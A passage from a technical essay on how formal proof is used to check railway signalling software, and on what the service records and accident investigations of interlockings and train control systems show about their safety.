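Dehbonei and Mejia explain that proof can replace unit tests because it covers every path through a procedure and every value of its variables, whereas a test checks only particular inputs. A similar argument applies to integration, because when one B component calls another, the proof obligations include showing that the call meets the conditions under which the other component works. Engineers still have to test the connections between B components and conventionally written software.

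Functional tests remain necessary to show whether the software does what the railway needs, because the proof shows only that the code agrees with the model. Matra had a validation team separate from the developers, and RATP carried out a second validation with other methods. RATP's team built 23 models of the safety functions with a simulation tool and ran more than 5,000 tests on benches that imitated the line in real time. The models also supplied the expected results, so the testers did not have to take them from Matra's work.

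A supplier that wanted to drop unit tests today would probably need to give more justification, because the approved combinations of techniques in EN 50716 require dynamic testing even when formal proof is used.

### How much the clean record shows

Behm and colleagues report that tests on the host and target computers, trials on the line and early service revealed no bugs in the proved software. An earlier, simpler system had produced several tens of bugs. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP as saying in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". According to Lecomte, the software was still at version 1.0 in 2009.

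This is a remarkable result for 86,000 lines of code, but the people who reported it worked for the supplier, and the comparison with the earlier system is loose because the two projects differed in more than the use of proof. Météor was also checked unusually closely. Lecomte writes that RATP had about as many people checking the process and its documents as the contractor had engineers producing software, and those checks may explain part of the result.

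Nobody has published a count of the errors that the proofs caught. On a conventional project, testers record how many faults they find and when. On Météor, when a proof failed, the engineer corrected the model and tried again. The number of these corrections matters because, if the models had few errors to begin with, the careful specification deserves most of the credit, and the proofs only confirmed models that were already mostly correct.

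Boulanger and Gallardo write that their validation team at RATP raised 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over three versions. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. These findings are compatible with the claim that no bug was found if Matra counted only departures from the formal specification, while RATP counted anything in the software that it considered wrong, including mistakes carried over from the specification. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break down the 110 anomalies, so it is unclear whether a proof should have excluded any of them.

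The statement "no bug was found" therefore means only that the later tests revealed no fault in the translation from specification to code. The evidence for that step is about as good as a single project can provide, because the tests were extensive and a team independent of the supplier ran many of them.

### Later projects in B

The next large project was the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007. By then Siemens had developed tools that automated most of the refinement steps. The tools generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B for the trackside software. The resulting code was about 10% less efficient, which Siemens accepted in return for much lower development costs.

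The table compares these projects with a typical onboard train protection program, whose figures come from *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020).

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle | Typical onboard program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 184,000 | 101,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 | 23,000 |
| Share proved interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% | 17% |

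The Roissy software was easier to prove automatically partly because it was mostly logic about routes and occupied sections, much like the toy interlocking. An onboard program also has to calculate braking curves from track gradients, and this arithmetic is probably harder for the prover.

The number of added rules differs even more. Roissy had 290. A separate prover confirmed 243 of them, and engineers validated 27 with partial help from a tool and checked the other 20 by hand. The typical onboard program has 3,000 added rules, about 450 (15%) of which need a manual proof. A person can make a mistake in any of these 450, and a wrong rule is dangerous, as described above. The number of rules checked by hand would therefore be useful in a safety case, perhaps more so than the percentage of automatic proofs that suppliers like to quote.

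According to the Siemens slides, proof took about 27% of the staff time. Another 18% went into reading the specification documents and asking questions about them, work that a conventional project can more easily postpone. Abrial reports that the requirements for Roissy came from an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and that engineers discovered some of the resulting problems only when they built the model.

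B is now a standard technique at two large suppliers. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that Siemens has adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, most recently Line 4 in Paris, and that about 100 metro lines worldwide use an Alstom train control product whose code comes from B models. Lecomte and colleagues put Alstom's share at 1,250 kilometres of line and a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. These figures show that customers and assessors accept the method, but they do not measure how many faults the software contains.

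The economic case is less certain. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites an analysis from 4SECURail, a European research project, in which the projected benefits of formal methods were about five times their costs. The ratio depends on what the analysts assumed about the costs of later corrections.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) shows how to check the trackside data of the European Train Control System against rules written in B. It also describes an earlier field demonstration in which a computer ran a B model directly, without first translating it into ordinary code, and controlled real trains with response times of 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. For programs proved in the usual way, *BARReL* (2026) presents a new link between Atelier B and Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after a small core program has checked every step. Atelier B itself was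 never formally developed, so this independent check would address a weakness.

### Proof for programs written another way

Paris's computer interlockings were not written in B. According to Bonvoisin's slides, RATP tried modelling interlocking principles in B and judged the approach not fully adequate. The language was too far from what signalling engineers know, and the suppliers instead described the logic in Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them.

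RATP could not insist on B for train control because European procurement rules require open competition, and only Alstom and Siemens used the method in the early 2000s. In its tender documents, RATP therefore asked for B or another method that the bidder could show had equivalent proving capacity. Because EN 50128 also accepted processes based entirely on tests, some suppliers chose tools that generate code from diagrams without any proof.

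RATP responded by proving the finished programs itself. Since 2010 it has used an approach called PERF, which translates a supplier's source code or diagrams into a mathematical model and searches for a proof of the safety requirements. The tool uses induction over the program's cycles, checking that a requirement holds in the first k cycles and that, if it holds for any k consecutive cycles, it also holds in the next. With k = 1 this is the same argument as for the toy interlocking. A larger k helps when a single cycle does not give enough information to rule out situations that can never arise. If the proof fails, the tool produces a sequence of events that breaks the requirement, and engineers examine whether it could occur on the railway.

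Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF has revealed unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed. RATP developed PERF and also uses it on work for others, so it has an interest in reporting this. Still, this is better evidence for the value of proof than the record of Météor, because it compares two methods on the same program, with proof applied after the suppliers had finished their own checks. PERF also appears affordable. The first use costs about as much as conventional validation, and replacing validation tests with proof reduced the overall validation workload by roughly 25%.

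To reach the SIL 4 limit with a feasible amount of testing, an assessor must start with a belief of about 0.99 that the program is fault-free. If proof finds an unsafe bug every time someone applies it to software that has already passed a supplier's validation, that belief is hard to defend for a program justified by process and tests alone. RATP corrected the bugs before the lines entered service, but other railways that rely on the same standards do not necessarily use proof to look for them.

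## What a proof leaves open

The B proof of Line 14's software shows that the code does what the formal model specifies, for every input that satisfies the model's assumptions. In the toy interlocking, one such assumption is that the conflict table is symmetric. People write both the model and the assumptions, and a mistake in either can remain after the proof is complete.

In the toy interlocking with its three routes, the table lists the conflict between the north and south routes twice, as (north, south) and (south, north). Suppose an engineer deletes both entries. Deleting only one would make the table asymmetrical, and the check on the table's properties would reject it. What remains is

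conflict = {(south, yard), (yard, south)}

This table is symmetrical and no route in it conflicts with itself, so the assumptions hold. The proof for locking a route has the same four cases as before, and the same reasoning settles each one because none of it mentions a particular route. Every proof obligation can still be proved, including those for the array version. In service, when the signaller requests the south route while the north route is locked, the program finds no conflict and clears both signals. The invariant still holds because north and south are no longer listed as a conflicting pair. Two trains can now collide on the points, although the program meets its specification.

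Missing data are one of several gaps that a completed proof leaves.

| What the proof does not establish | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| The model matches the written requirements | The requirements keep a route locked until the whole train has cleared the points, but the model releases it when the front of the train has |
| The requirements prevent the hazard | Nobody asked for a safety margin beyond the south signal, so a train that brakes late stops on the points |
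| The track data are right | The north/south conflict is missing |
| Sensors and unproved software behave as assumed | Rust on the rails hides a light vehicle from the track detector |
| The proof tools are sound | A false rule in the prover lets it accept a lock operation without a check |

Other proof methods have the same gaps, because every proof starts from statements that it does not prove. To address the gap in the tools, RATP had a second prover built to check the first. The remaining gaps needed other kinds of work.

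### Comparing the model with the requirements

On Météor, engineers compared the formal model with the written requirements by reading both. Behm and colleagues called this the most important and most complicated step of the validation. A prover cannot do it, because the requirements are written in ordinary prose. For example, one requirement might be that the software shall not clear a signal while a conflicting route is in force. The toy model expresses this as a condition on the set of locked routes. A reader has to decide whether "in force" means the same as "locked", and whether a route is still in force after the signaller has cancelled it while a train is approaching. RATP's validators made a long list of criticisms, which suggests that there was a lot to clarify.

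Formalising a requirement helps, because a formula has to settle questions that a sentence can leave open. Dmitrieva gives an example from the computer interlockings in Paris. The requirement is that points must not move while a train is approaching the signal in front of them. The first version of the formula is

approach zone occupied ⇒ no command to move the points

Taken literally, this would also freeze the points whenever a train was waiting at a red signal. The second version therefore counts a train as approaching only if the zone is occupied and either the signal is green or its timer is still running. The timer presumably covers the period just after the signal returns to red, when a train may be too close to stop.

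Dmitrieva's slides also describe an onboard computer on Line 13 whose code used cab B as the leading cab at start-up, although the requirement specified cab A. The engineer noted the discrepancy in a comment and used the code's value in the formula. A proof with that value shows only that the code is consistent with itself on this point. Somebody who knows the trains has to decide which cab is right.

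Météor used basic machines for the unproved parts. A basic machine is a component of a B model that has a specification but no B code. It stands for something outside the proof, such as a hand-written routine that reads an input, and the proof of the rest of the program assumes that this specification holds. At the junction, a basic machine could specify that the operation read_points returns "locked" only if the rails have moved fully and locked. If the hand-written routine sometimes returns the value from the previous cycle, the proof still succeeds, but the signal can turn green while the points are moving. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the sensor is reliable, and review and test the routine against its specification, which states the proof's assumptions precisely enough to test.

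### Checking the track data

A supplier can prove the generic program once, but the data are new at every site. Since 1992, Belgian railways have used Solid State Interlocking (SSI), the British system from 1985. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers there check a station's data. The engineer who wrote the data first tests whether the system responds properly to the signaller's commands. An independent tester then tries each command with every possible value of each condition that should affect it. Finally, the engineer in charge of the project reviews the data.

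This procedure easily finds a missing condition for a green signal. It is much worse at finding errors that appear only when several routes are active at once, because nobody can try all the combinations. The small station of Namêche has 14 routes, which gives 91 pairs and 364 sets of three. The result can also depend on the order of the commands and where the trains are.

Busard and colleagues wrote a tool that translates the station's data into a model. A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, then searched for violations of 139 safety formulas. They based the formulas and the model of train movements on the track layout, not on the data under test. The invariant in the toy interlocking cannot expose a missing table entry, because the program and the invariant refer to the same table. The Namêche model instead defines a collision as two trains on the same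 piece of track, whatever the data contain. When they deliberately left out the lock on one section of a route, the tool found a sequence of events in which two trains collide head-on. When they assigned the wrong lock to a set of points, it found that the points could move under a train.

In the model, trains always obey signals, their speed plays no role, and there are no level crossings or neighbouring interlockings. Even with these simplifications, seven of the formulas took ten hours to check after the researchers had made the model checker about ten times faster. Larger stations needed a different approach.

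One option is to check the tables directly, without simulating trains. For SACEM and Météor, RATP had written separate data-checking programs, which Bonvoisin says later became very difficult to maintain. In 2009 it redesigned a tool called OVADO so that engineers can write the rules in the B language and apply them to any line's data. A rule for the junction might require the conflict table to include every pair of routes that use the same points. OVADO would then report the missing north/south pair, provided that each route's list of points is correct. Those lists have to come from the track plan, which someone has to compare with the actual track.

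Siemens built a similar tool. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a first test on deliberately corrupted data, the tool found four errors where Siemens expected three. The extra one was a real defect that manual review had missed. A single defect is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that careful manual review can miss errors in the data.

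### SafeCap on British interlockings

SafeCap, a tool that began as research at Newcastle University, checks Solid State Interlocking (SSI) data for British main lines. The data resemble a program because they contain the conditions and commands for each route request. In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2022), Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues explain that SafeCap breaks the data down into individual state changes, typically about 10,000 per interlocking. For each change, it tries to prove that each of 55 signalling principles still holds afterwards. One principle is that points may receive a command to move only if all the track detectors over them show clear.

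This is the same induction as in the toy interlocking, and it avoids going through the system's roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The largest of three recent projects had 190 routes and 112,560 state changes, giving about 6.2 million proof obligations. SafeCap checked them in less than four and a half minutes on a 16-core PC.

By 2022, engineers had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings from several suppliers. Six were trials, in which it consistently found the known errors, some of them planted, within minutes, whereas manual checking takes weeks. The other 20 were live projects. Some of its findings were errors that engineers had to correct. Others were false alarms, intentional exceptions, such as letting one train couple to the front of another, or vulnerabilities, meaning violations that cannot occur now but could after a change to apparently unrelated data.

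The false alarms and vulnerabilities both arise from data that test a principle only in some places and infer it elsewhere. Engineers wrote data this way because early computers were slow. Suppose two sets of points always move together, and a route crosses them in several sections. The data may test only whether the last section is free, because a train releases the sections in order and the earlier ones must then be free too. A prover reports a false violation unless it is given this order, and an engineer who does not know about the order may later change it and create a real violation.

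Iliasov and colleagues give no count for each kind of finding, so it is unclear how many dangerous errors would have reached service without SafeCap. They also developed the tool, so they have an interest in its success. But the method avoids the weak point of the manual procedure in Belgium, which depends on someone thinking of the right test.

In the 2022 paper, SafeCap was an advisory check used alongside the manual checks and tests. If it replaced them, an error it missed could go into service, so its developers were preparing a safety case for that use. One question in such a case is whether the prover is sound, because the team wrote its own to make the proofs fast enough. In *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (2025), Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky formalise the proof rules in Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant.

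SafeCap's results also hold only if the equipment stands where the plan shows it and the wiring connects each input and output to the function assigned to it in the data. Most British track plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files, so a person first has to turn the plan into a model, which can introduce mistakes.

### Proving the whole system

RATP and Thales applied proof to a complete interlocking program together with its site data. *Safety Demonstration for a Rail Signaling Application in Nominal and Degraded Modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014) covers both normal operation and operation with failed equipment. RATP first tried the method alongside conventional tests on Line 3bis in 2009, as ter Beek and colleagues report, and then used it for the interlockings on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

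The safety rules are short, like the one about the approach zone, but to prove them engineers also have to model the program's surroundings, including how trains move from one detector to the next. Dmitrieva calls that model "rather complex". If it allows too much, the tool reports impossible accidents, such as a train jumping over a section of track, and if it allows too little, the proof misses real ones. For example, if the model assumes that trains never roll backwards, the tool will not detect that points can move behind a train that then rolls back onto them.

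A B proof of the software likewise shows only that the program agrees with its specification. Alstom had developed the trackside computer of its train control product in B, but that did not show that the specified algorithm keeps trains apart. Alstom therefore worked with CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf to build a further model in Event-B, a version of B for whole systems. The model links the actual positions of the trains to the protected zones that the software calculates around them.

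RATP commissioned a more ambitious analysis of Octys, its radio-based train control system for existing metro lines. RATP can buy the onboard and trackside parts of Octys from different suppliers, because a common specification divides the work among them. According to *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Déharbe et al., 2017), the whole system could be unsafe even if every part met its own requirements, and RATP would probably be responsible for the failure. CLEARSY had to prove from the specifications of the parts that trains cannot collide, exceed their speed limits or derail on unlocked points.

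One function in the analysis deals with broken track detectors. A broken detector reports its section as occupied, which is safe but blocks traffic. Octys therefore also tracks the trains itself, and the interlocking treats a section as free if either the detector or Octys reports it free. So when a train enters a section, the interlocking treats it as occupied only once both report it occupied. The detector takes about 0.2 seconds, but Octys takes longer because it has to send and process messages.

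This creates a risk that a train disappears for a moment. The interlocking might already see the section behind the train as free and not yet see the section ahead as occupied, and could then unlock points under the train. Suppose the front of the train enters the new section at time a and the rear leaves the old one at time b. The interlocking sees the new section as occupied at a + Tmax at the latest, and the old one as free at b + Tmin at the earliest. The train stays visible if the first comes no later than the second:

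a + Tmax ≤ b + Tmin, and therefore Tmax − Tmin ≤ b − a

The difference b − a is the time the train takes to travel its own length. It is smallest for the shortest train at the highest speed, so the condition for the whole line is

Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed

For a 75-metre train travelling at 20 metres per second (illustrative figures), the two delays may differ by at most 3.75 seconds. Octys's real parameters meet this condition, but the specification contained neither the condition nor the argument for it, so an engineer who later changed a parameter could have violated the condition without warning.

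CLEARSY's engineers recorded every hypothesis that a proof needed. Most were requirements from the existing documents. Some were unstated assumptions that a specialist had to confirm, and others were new properties that needed their own proof. The engineers also checked that the proof failed when they removed the hypotheses that their reasoning required. If a proof still succeeds without a hypothesis it should need, the model probably contains too strong an assumption somewhere else.

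The proof did not cover the old interlocking because the documents did not include its design. CLEARSY assumed that it had been safe before Octys and proved that the functions Octys adds do not make it unsafe. The analysis was still unfinished in 2017. Comptier and colleagues describe requirements that needed clarification, but no case in which the existing system was unsafe. The clearest benefit of the analysis by then was therefore an explicit list of what the system's safety depends on. CLEARSY's *Formal Proof Process for the Safety of a Signaling System* describes a second phase, which checks that the suppliers and the operating procedures satisfy each hypothesis on such a list.

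Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP had almost mastered its safety-critical software but was far from mastering whole systems. His long-term goal was to derive the requirements for each part from a system proof and then prove that the part's software meets them. Fewer of one team's assumptions would then go unchecked by another, but people would still need to confirm the hypotheses about brakes, track and staff.

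### Why signalling can be specified

However far a proof is extended, it rests on statements that people have to accept without proof. In signalling, these statements are short and fairly few. At Namêche, they include the rules that two trains are never on the same piece of track, that points never move under a train, and that a signal turns green only if every section of the route is clear. They refer to routes, points and track sections. Unlike the content of a camera image, each of these has only a few possible states, and equipment reports most of them directly.

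For a real main line, a successful SafeCap proof shows that the interlocking follows the signalling principles, which specify, for example, how much clear track a route needs beyond a red signal in case a train overruns it. It does not show that trains never collide. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to verify that in the strict sense, because drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and staff sometimes have to bring two trains together to couple them. The claim that the principles make collisions rare enough depends on expert review and some two centuries of experience operating railways.

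Signalling principles differ between railways and change over time. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) report that SafeCap now groups its properties into "dialects" so that users can select the set that applies. The choice matters because a proof covers only the selected properties. In *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification* (2024), Iliasov and colleagues accordingly treat developing these properties as a separate engineering task, with regression tests after each change.

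Within one railway, however, the rules are written down, and two engineers who apply them to the same state of a junction should reach the same verdict. This agreement makes it possible to write a specification and to find mistakes in it. Any signalling engineer who compares the shortened conflict table with the track plan would agree that the north and south routes use the same points and that the table should list them as conflicting.

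## What decades of service show

Some mistakes pass every check before a line opens and are found only in operation. Computer interlockings have run for about four decades, long enough to ask how often they have failed dangerously. Suppliers and railways seldom publish how many systems are in service, and publish failures even less often. Short nevertheless tried in 2019 to estimate the rate of dangerous failures, to see whether the expert opinion behind the SIL table was right.

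### Seven hundred million hours

The method is to multiply the number of SIL 4 units by the hours each has run, then divide the number of accidents by the result. Most of the numbers come from manufacturers' data sheets, though few data sheets include them. For Solid State Interlocking (SSI), the two suppliers told Short in 2007 that about 750 systems were in service. He assumed that the number had grown evenly from zero in 1985, which gives an average of 375 systems over 22 years, or 72 million hours. He then assumed that all 750 kept running until 2019 and that nobody installed more, which adds 79 million hours.

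For the onboard computers of the European Train Control System (ETCS), he derived 900 million hours from a chart by UNIFE, the association of European rail suppliers. He counted only a third of those hours because trains do not run around the clock and the chart includes vehicles under contract.

| Equipment | Data | Assumption | Hours | Highest accident rate per hour, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
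| ETCS onboard units | 12,950 vehicles in 2018 | A third of the gross hours | 3 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| SSI | 750 systems in 2007 | Even growth from 1985, none after 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Westrace interlocking | 1,200 applications in 2014 | Even growth over 20 years, none after | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlocking | 20,000 signals in 2014 | 50 signals per interlocking, even growth over 25 years, none after | 0.6 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
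| Elektra interlocking | 310 systems in 2016 | Even growth from 1989, none after | 0.5 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **All five** | | | **7.1 × 10⁸** | **4.2 × 10⁻⁹** |

The last column is not in the paper. It applies the formula for failure-free testing to each row.

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system, and argued that the public would have heard of one. Since zero accidents would imply that none would ever happen, he calculated as if there had been one. One accident in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which he regarded as a reasonable upper limit. It is a rather weak limit, because at that rate there would still be a 37% chance of no accident in all those hours. The 95% confidence limit is three times higher, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is still inside the SIL 4 band.

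Some of these interlockings are older than the European standards. Short included them because the standards codified good practice that the same engineers had already developed. That is plausible, but it means the clean record may be due as much to a small group of experienced signalling engineers as to the list of techniques their successors now follow.

### One pool, five products

On its own, none of the four interlockings' service records meets the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the ETCS units' record only just does. The pooled figure looks better because it is an average over all the hours. If Elektra caused accidents at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the other four products never caused any, the average would be exactly 4.2 × 10⁻⁹. The pooled figure is therefore compatible with one product being six times worse than the limit, so it does not show that the particular product a railway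 buys meets the limit.

Even the rows for single products overstate the operating hours of any one program. The ETCS row combines computers from several suppliers. Every product has gone through many software versions. Under Littlewood's rule, a repaired program counts as a new one, so most of the hours belong to versions that no longer exist. Each interlocking also has its own application data.

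### From accidents to unsafe failures

The SIL table limits dangerous failures, most of which do not lead to an accident. Short estimated the number of failures per accident by analogy with trains that pass a red signal. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, a little over 200 such events a year had the potential to cause an accident, and four accidents resulted, or one for every 500 events. If the same ratio holds for signalling failures, the one assumed accident implies about 500 unsafe failures. Using a range of 100 to 1,000 failures per accident, he estimated 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band. He conceded that on this evidence SIL 4 "has not yet surpassed the intended safety performance of SIL2".

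The ratio could be wrong in either direction. A driver who passes a red signal is often already braking and may have spare track beyond the signal, whereas a driver with a false green has no reason to brake. False greens may therefore lead to accidents more often, which would mean there were fewer than 500 of them. Other failures, such as a lost speed limit on a quiet line, probably lead to accidents less often, which would mean the true number of failures is higher.

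Short then estimated what more complete data would show. He doubled the hours for interlockings and supposed that each interlocking had 25 trackside control units and 25 axle counter evaluators (computers that detect trains by counting wheels). This brings the rate down to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. About 97% of the hours in this estimate come from the two guesses of 25, and Short called the result a conjecture. Adding small units to the count also lowers the rate per unit without making a junction any safer, because trains at a junction that depends on 25 evaluators are exposed to the failures of all 25. He concluded that the published data were insufficient for a definitive answer.

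SSI can also be checked more directly, without the analogy. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2010) reviewed a false green signal at Milton Keynes and learned of four other cases between 2005 and 2009, at Rugby, Glasgow Central, Peterborough and Shenfield, in which errors in SSI data had gone undetected until after the interlocking entered service. If all five count as unsafe failures, the rate is 5 in 1.5 × 10⁸ hours, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A product exactly at the SIL 4 limit would have one or two failures in that time on average, and would have five or more only about one time in fifty. If only Milton Keynes counts, the rate is 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is inside the SIL 4 band.

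One body came across these cases in one country over five years, so the true number is probably higher. Short had heard first-hand accounts of "two or three" unsafe failures in products he did not name, one of them in testing before the system entered service. The failure rate for SSI with its data therefore seems more likely to be somewhat above the SIL 4 limit than below it. That is lower than Short's range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and much too low for the public to notice from the number of accidents.

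### The hours of Line 14

The best-known record for proved software is much shorter. In slides on the project, Boulanger reports that Line 14, which opened on 15 October 1998, has 19 trains and has run without problems. If those trains had run day and night until December 2026, they would have accumulated 4.7 million hours. With no dangerous failures, that would support a dangerous failure rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 2 band. The metro closes at night, so the actual hours are fewer and the rate they can support is higher. Reaching the SIL 4 limit in the same 28 years would have taken about 1,200 trains from the line's first day.

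A larger fleet on a longer line adds operating hours, but the software has also changed. When the line was extended in 2024, CLEARSY described the line's software as "initially developed" with B, and an extension requires at least new track data. The evidence that the program was unchanged extends only to 2009, when it was still at version 1.0. By then, 19 trains could have run for at most 1.8 million hours.

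Those hours are stronger evidence for someone who already had good reason to trust the program. In the worst case, an assessor who was 95% sure in 1998 that the software was fault-free needs about 1.9 million failure-free hours to put the chance of a dangerous failure in the next hour below 10⁻⁸. Version 1.0 had nearly reached that total by 2009, if it ran unchanged and someone would have noticed every failure. So Line 14's service record can support a SIL 4 claim, but only if the proof and the checks around it justify the initial 95% confidence.

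### Accidents outside the count

The premise that no accident had happened is doubtful, because two types of equipment for which Short said suppliers claim SIL 4 had been involved in accidents by 2019. One is the radio block centre, the control-centre computer that sends ETCS trains their permission to move. The other is communications-based train control (CBTC), the radio-based system of many metros, in which computers keep a protected zone around each train. Short had no figures for the operating hours of either.

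On 15 November 2017, a passenger train at Joo Koon station in Singapore ran into the train in front, injuring 37 people, none of them with lasting injuries. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) gave the root cause as a logic problem in the new CBTC software, which could not handle a particular combination of failures that arose because the line was running its old and new signalling systems side by side. According to the motoring magazine Torque, a trackside circuit incompatible with the new system had removed the front train's protected zone, so it stood at the platform without protection. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) added that the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated the sequence, and that neither the control centre nor the drivers knew the protection could disappear.

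The hazard analysis should have caught this, since its purpose is to find such sequences before anyone writes the software. Proving the program against its specification would not have helped if the specification omitted the sequence. A proof of the whole system, like the one for Octys in Paris, might have helped, because its engineers would have had to write down the assumptions about the old circuits that were built into the new computers.

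Ten years earlier, on 16 October 2007, a freight train derailed at Frutigen in Switzerland, at the entrance to the new Lötschberg base line. According to the official accident report, *Schlussbericht der Unfalluntersuchungsstelle Bahnen und Schiffe über die Entgleisung von Güterzug 43647* (Gross, 2008), a dispatcher set an emergency stop on the route to let another train go first. The freight train was passing from conventional signalling into the ETCS area, and because of an error in the radio block centre, the stop had no effect on trains in that transition. The train therefore kept its permission to cross a set of points. Its driver had received an emergency message and stopped, but the dispatcher believed that the permission now ended before the points and allowed him to continue to its end. Meanwhile the interlocking had released the route, and the dispatcher had moved the points for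 the other train. The driver saw their position too late. Nobody was hurt, including the 19 lorry drivers on board, and the damage came to about 750,000 Swiss francs.

Here the interlocking treated the route as free while the train still had permission to use it. Tests of the radio block centre should have included an emergency stop during the transition, because testers are supposed to choose cases at the edges of what a system permits. The interlocking at Frutigen was, according to the same report, an Elektra, one of the five counted products, but the error was in the radio block centre.

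The two accidents are consistent with the zero for the five products in the table, but not with a zero for SIL 4 signalling as a whole. A corrected estimate for the whole would have to add the missing operating hours as well as the missing accidents. For metros, Short offered a rough guess of 5,000 onboard units. If these had run continuously for ten years, one accident would mean a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Accidents are still very rare on this estimate, but the margin is no longer comfortable.

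A much worse accident may belong in the same list. On 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou in China, killing 40 people and injuring 172 (Han 2012). Railway Gazette reports that a blown fuse in an LKD2-T1 signal assembly had apparently disabled the train detection, and that a signal then wrongly showed green. A blown fuse is a random failure, but the equipment should have switched the signal to red, and Han quotes the official report as citing "serious design flaws" in the train control system. It is unclear whether the equipment had been accepted at SIL 4, but if it had, this accident would outweigh all the others.

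The cases investigated since 2020 include no further software accidents. RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023) groups that incident with a collision at Waterloo in 2017 and a derailment at Dalwhinnie in 2021. In all three, a signal or its equivalent failed to protect a train because signalling work had introduced a wiring fault that testing missed. These were also systematic failures, but no program was at fault. In Hong Kong, the operator suspended the launch of new signalling on the East Rail line on the eve of its opening. The South China Morning Post reported that a fault could make a train follow the route of the train before it. Siemens and the operator had known of the fault but regarded it as resolved once they had identified a correction, according to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following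 review*. The new system entered service the following February, after Siemens had removed the software module responsible.

### Conflicts that went missing

Two investigations describe the kind of failure used in the junction example, in which the computer works correctly but lacks the information that two movements conflict.

On 29 December 2008, one day after new signalling entered service at Milton Keynes, a driver waiting at a red signal saw it turn green while another train was still visible on the line ahead. The signal's data omitted the detectors for part of the track beyond it. Two neighbouring interlockings shared the station area. The designer for one had changed the messages between them at a late stage, and the designer for the other did not fully understand the consequences. A checker and a tester then each missed the omission.

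Process rigour should have caught this omission. There were enough checks on paper, but they were not independent in practice. RAIB found that checkers had received poor-quality data, that some data had gone directly to the testers, and that the checkers had not used the search tools available to them. It also found that correcting an earlier error had introduced more wrong data, which is the risk that led Littlewood to discount the hours before a repair. A tool like SafeCap looks for this type of omission. In 2010, RAIB was still criticising the industry's own investigation for not considering such automatic tools.

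The second case was the collision on the Tsuen Wan line in Hong Kong. The most detailed account is the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which supervises railway safety there. On 18 March 2019, after passenger service ended, the operator MTR rehearsed a computer failure on the new CBTC system with 34 trains. At 2:44 a.m., a train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another leaving over the same crossover at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day.

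The new system had three computers for each zone. The second kept the same data as the first so that it could take over at once, and MTR had asked for a third in case both failed. The supplier, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, designed the system not to copy certain data to the third computer, so that a data error could not bring down all three. This data included the conflict zones, which prevent two trains from using a crossover together. The third computer was meant to rebuild them when it took over. A paper for Hong Kong's Legislative Council reports that the supplier noticed in June 2017 that the program did not follow this design, and changed it in July. The change contained a mistake, and the routine that should have rebuilt the conflict zones did not run. When the third computer took over in the rehearsal, it had no conflict zone at Central and let both trains onto the crossover.

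The process should have caught the mistake in several places during the 20 months that it was in the software:

- **Requirements:** The design documents listed some data that the third computer would not receive, but did not mention the conflict zones, so the later checks had no requirement to test against.
- **Hazard analysis:** The supplier did not fully assess the risks of adding a third computer, although none of its existing products had one like it.
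- **Testing:** Nobody had run a full simulation of conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer, either in the factory or on site.
- **Assessment:** The independent assessor warned in October 2018, and again in February and March 2019, that it did not believe the system fully met the standards. But its task was to judge readiness for passengers, and did not extend to test runs with trains.

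Consultants to EMSD concluded that the supplier's work had not met EN 50128 and EN 50129, which the contract required. Defenders of the standards can therefore argue that the process did not fail, because the supplier did not follow it. The supplier had nonetheless produced a safety case and a safety certificate, and only the assessor's persistence gave MTR a reason to doubt them. MTR postponed the opening but continued the rehearsals.

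A proof in the B method would have caught the mistake only if it had covered the rebuilding of the conflict zones. The proof for the toy interlocking succeeds even with an empty conflict table, which allows every route to be locked at the same time.

The collision happened in a rehearsal, so it does not count against the service record. It supports the case for testing with real trains, because the rehearsal exposed the fault before any passenger was on board, though it took a collision to do so.

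### A check that shared its source

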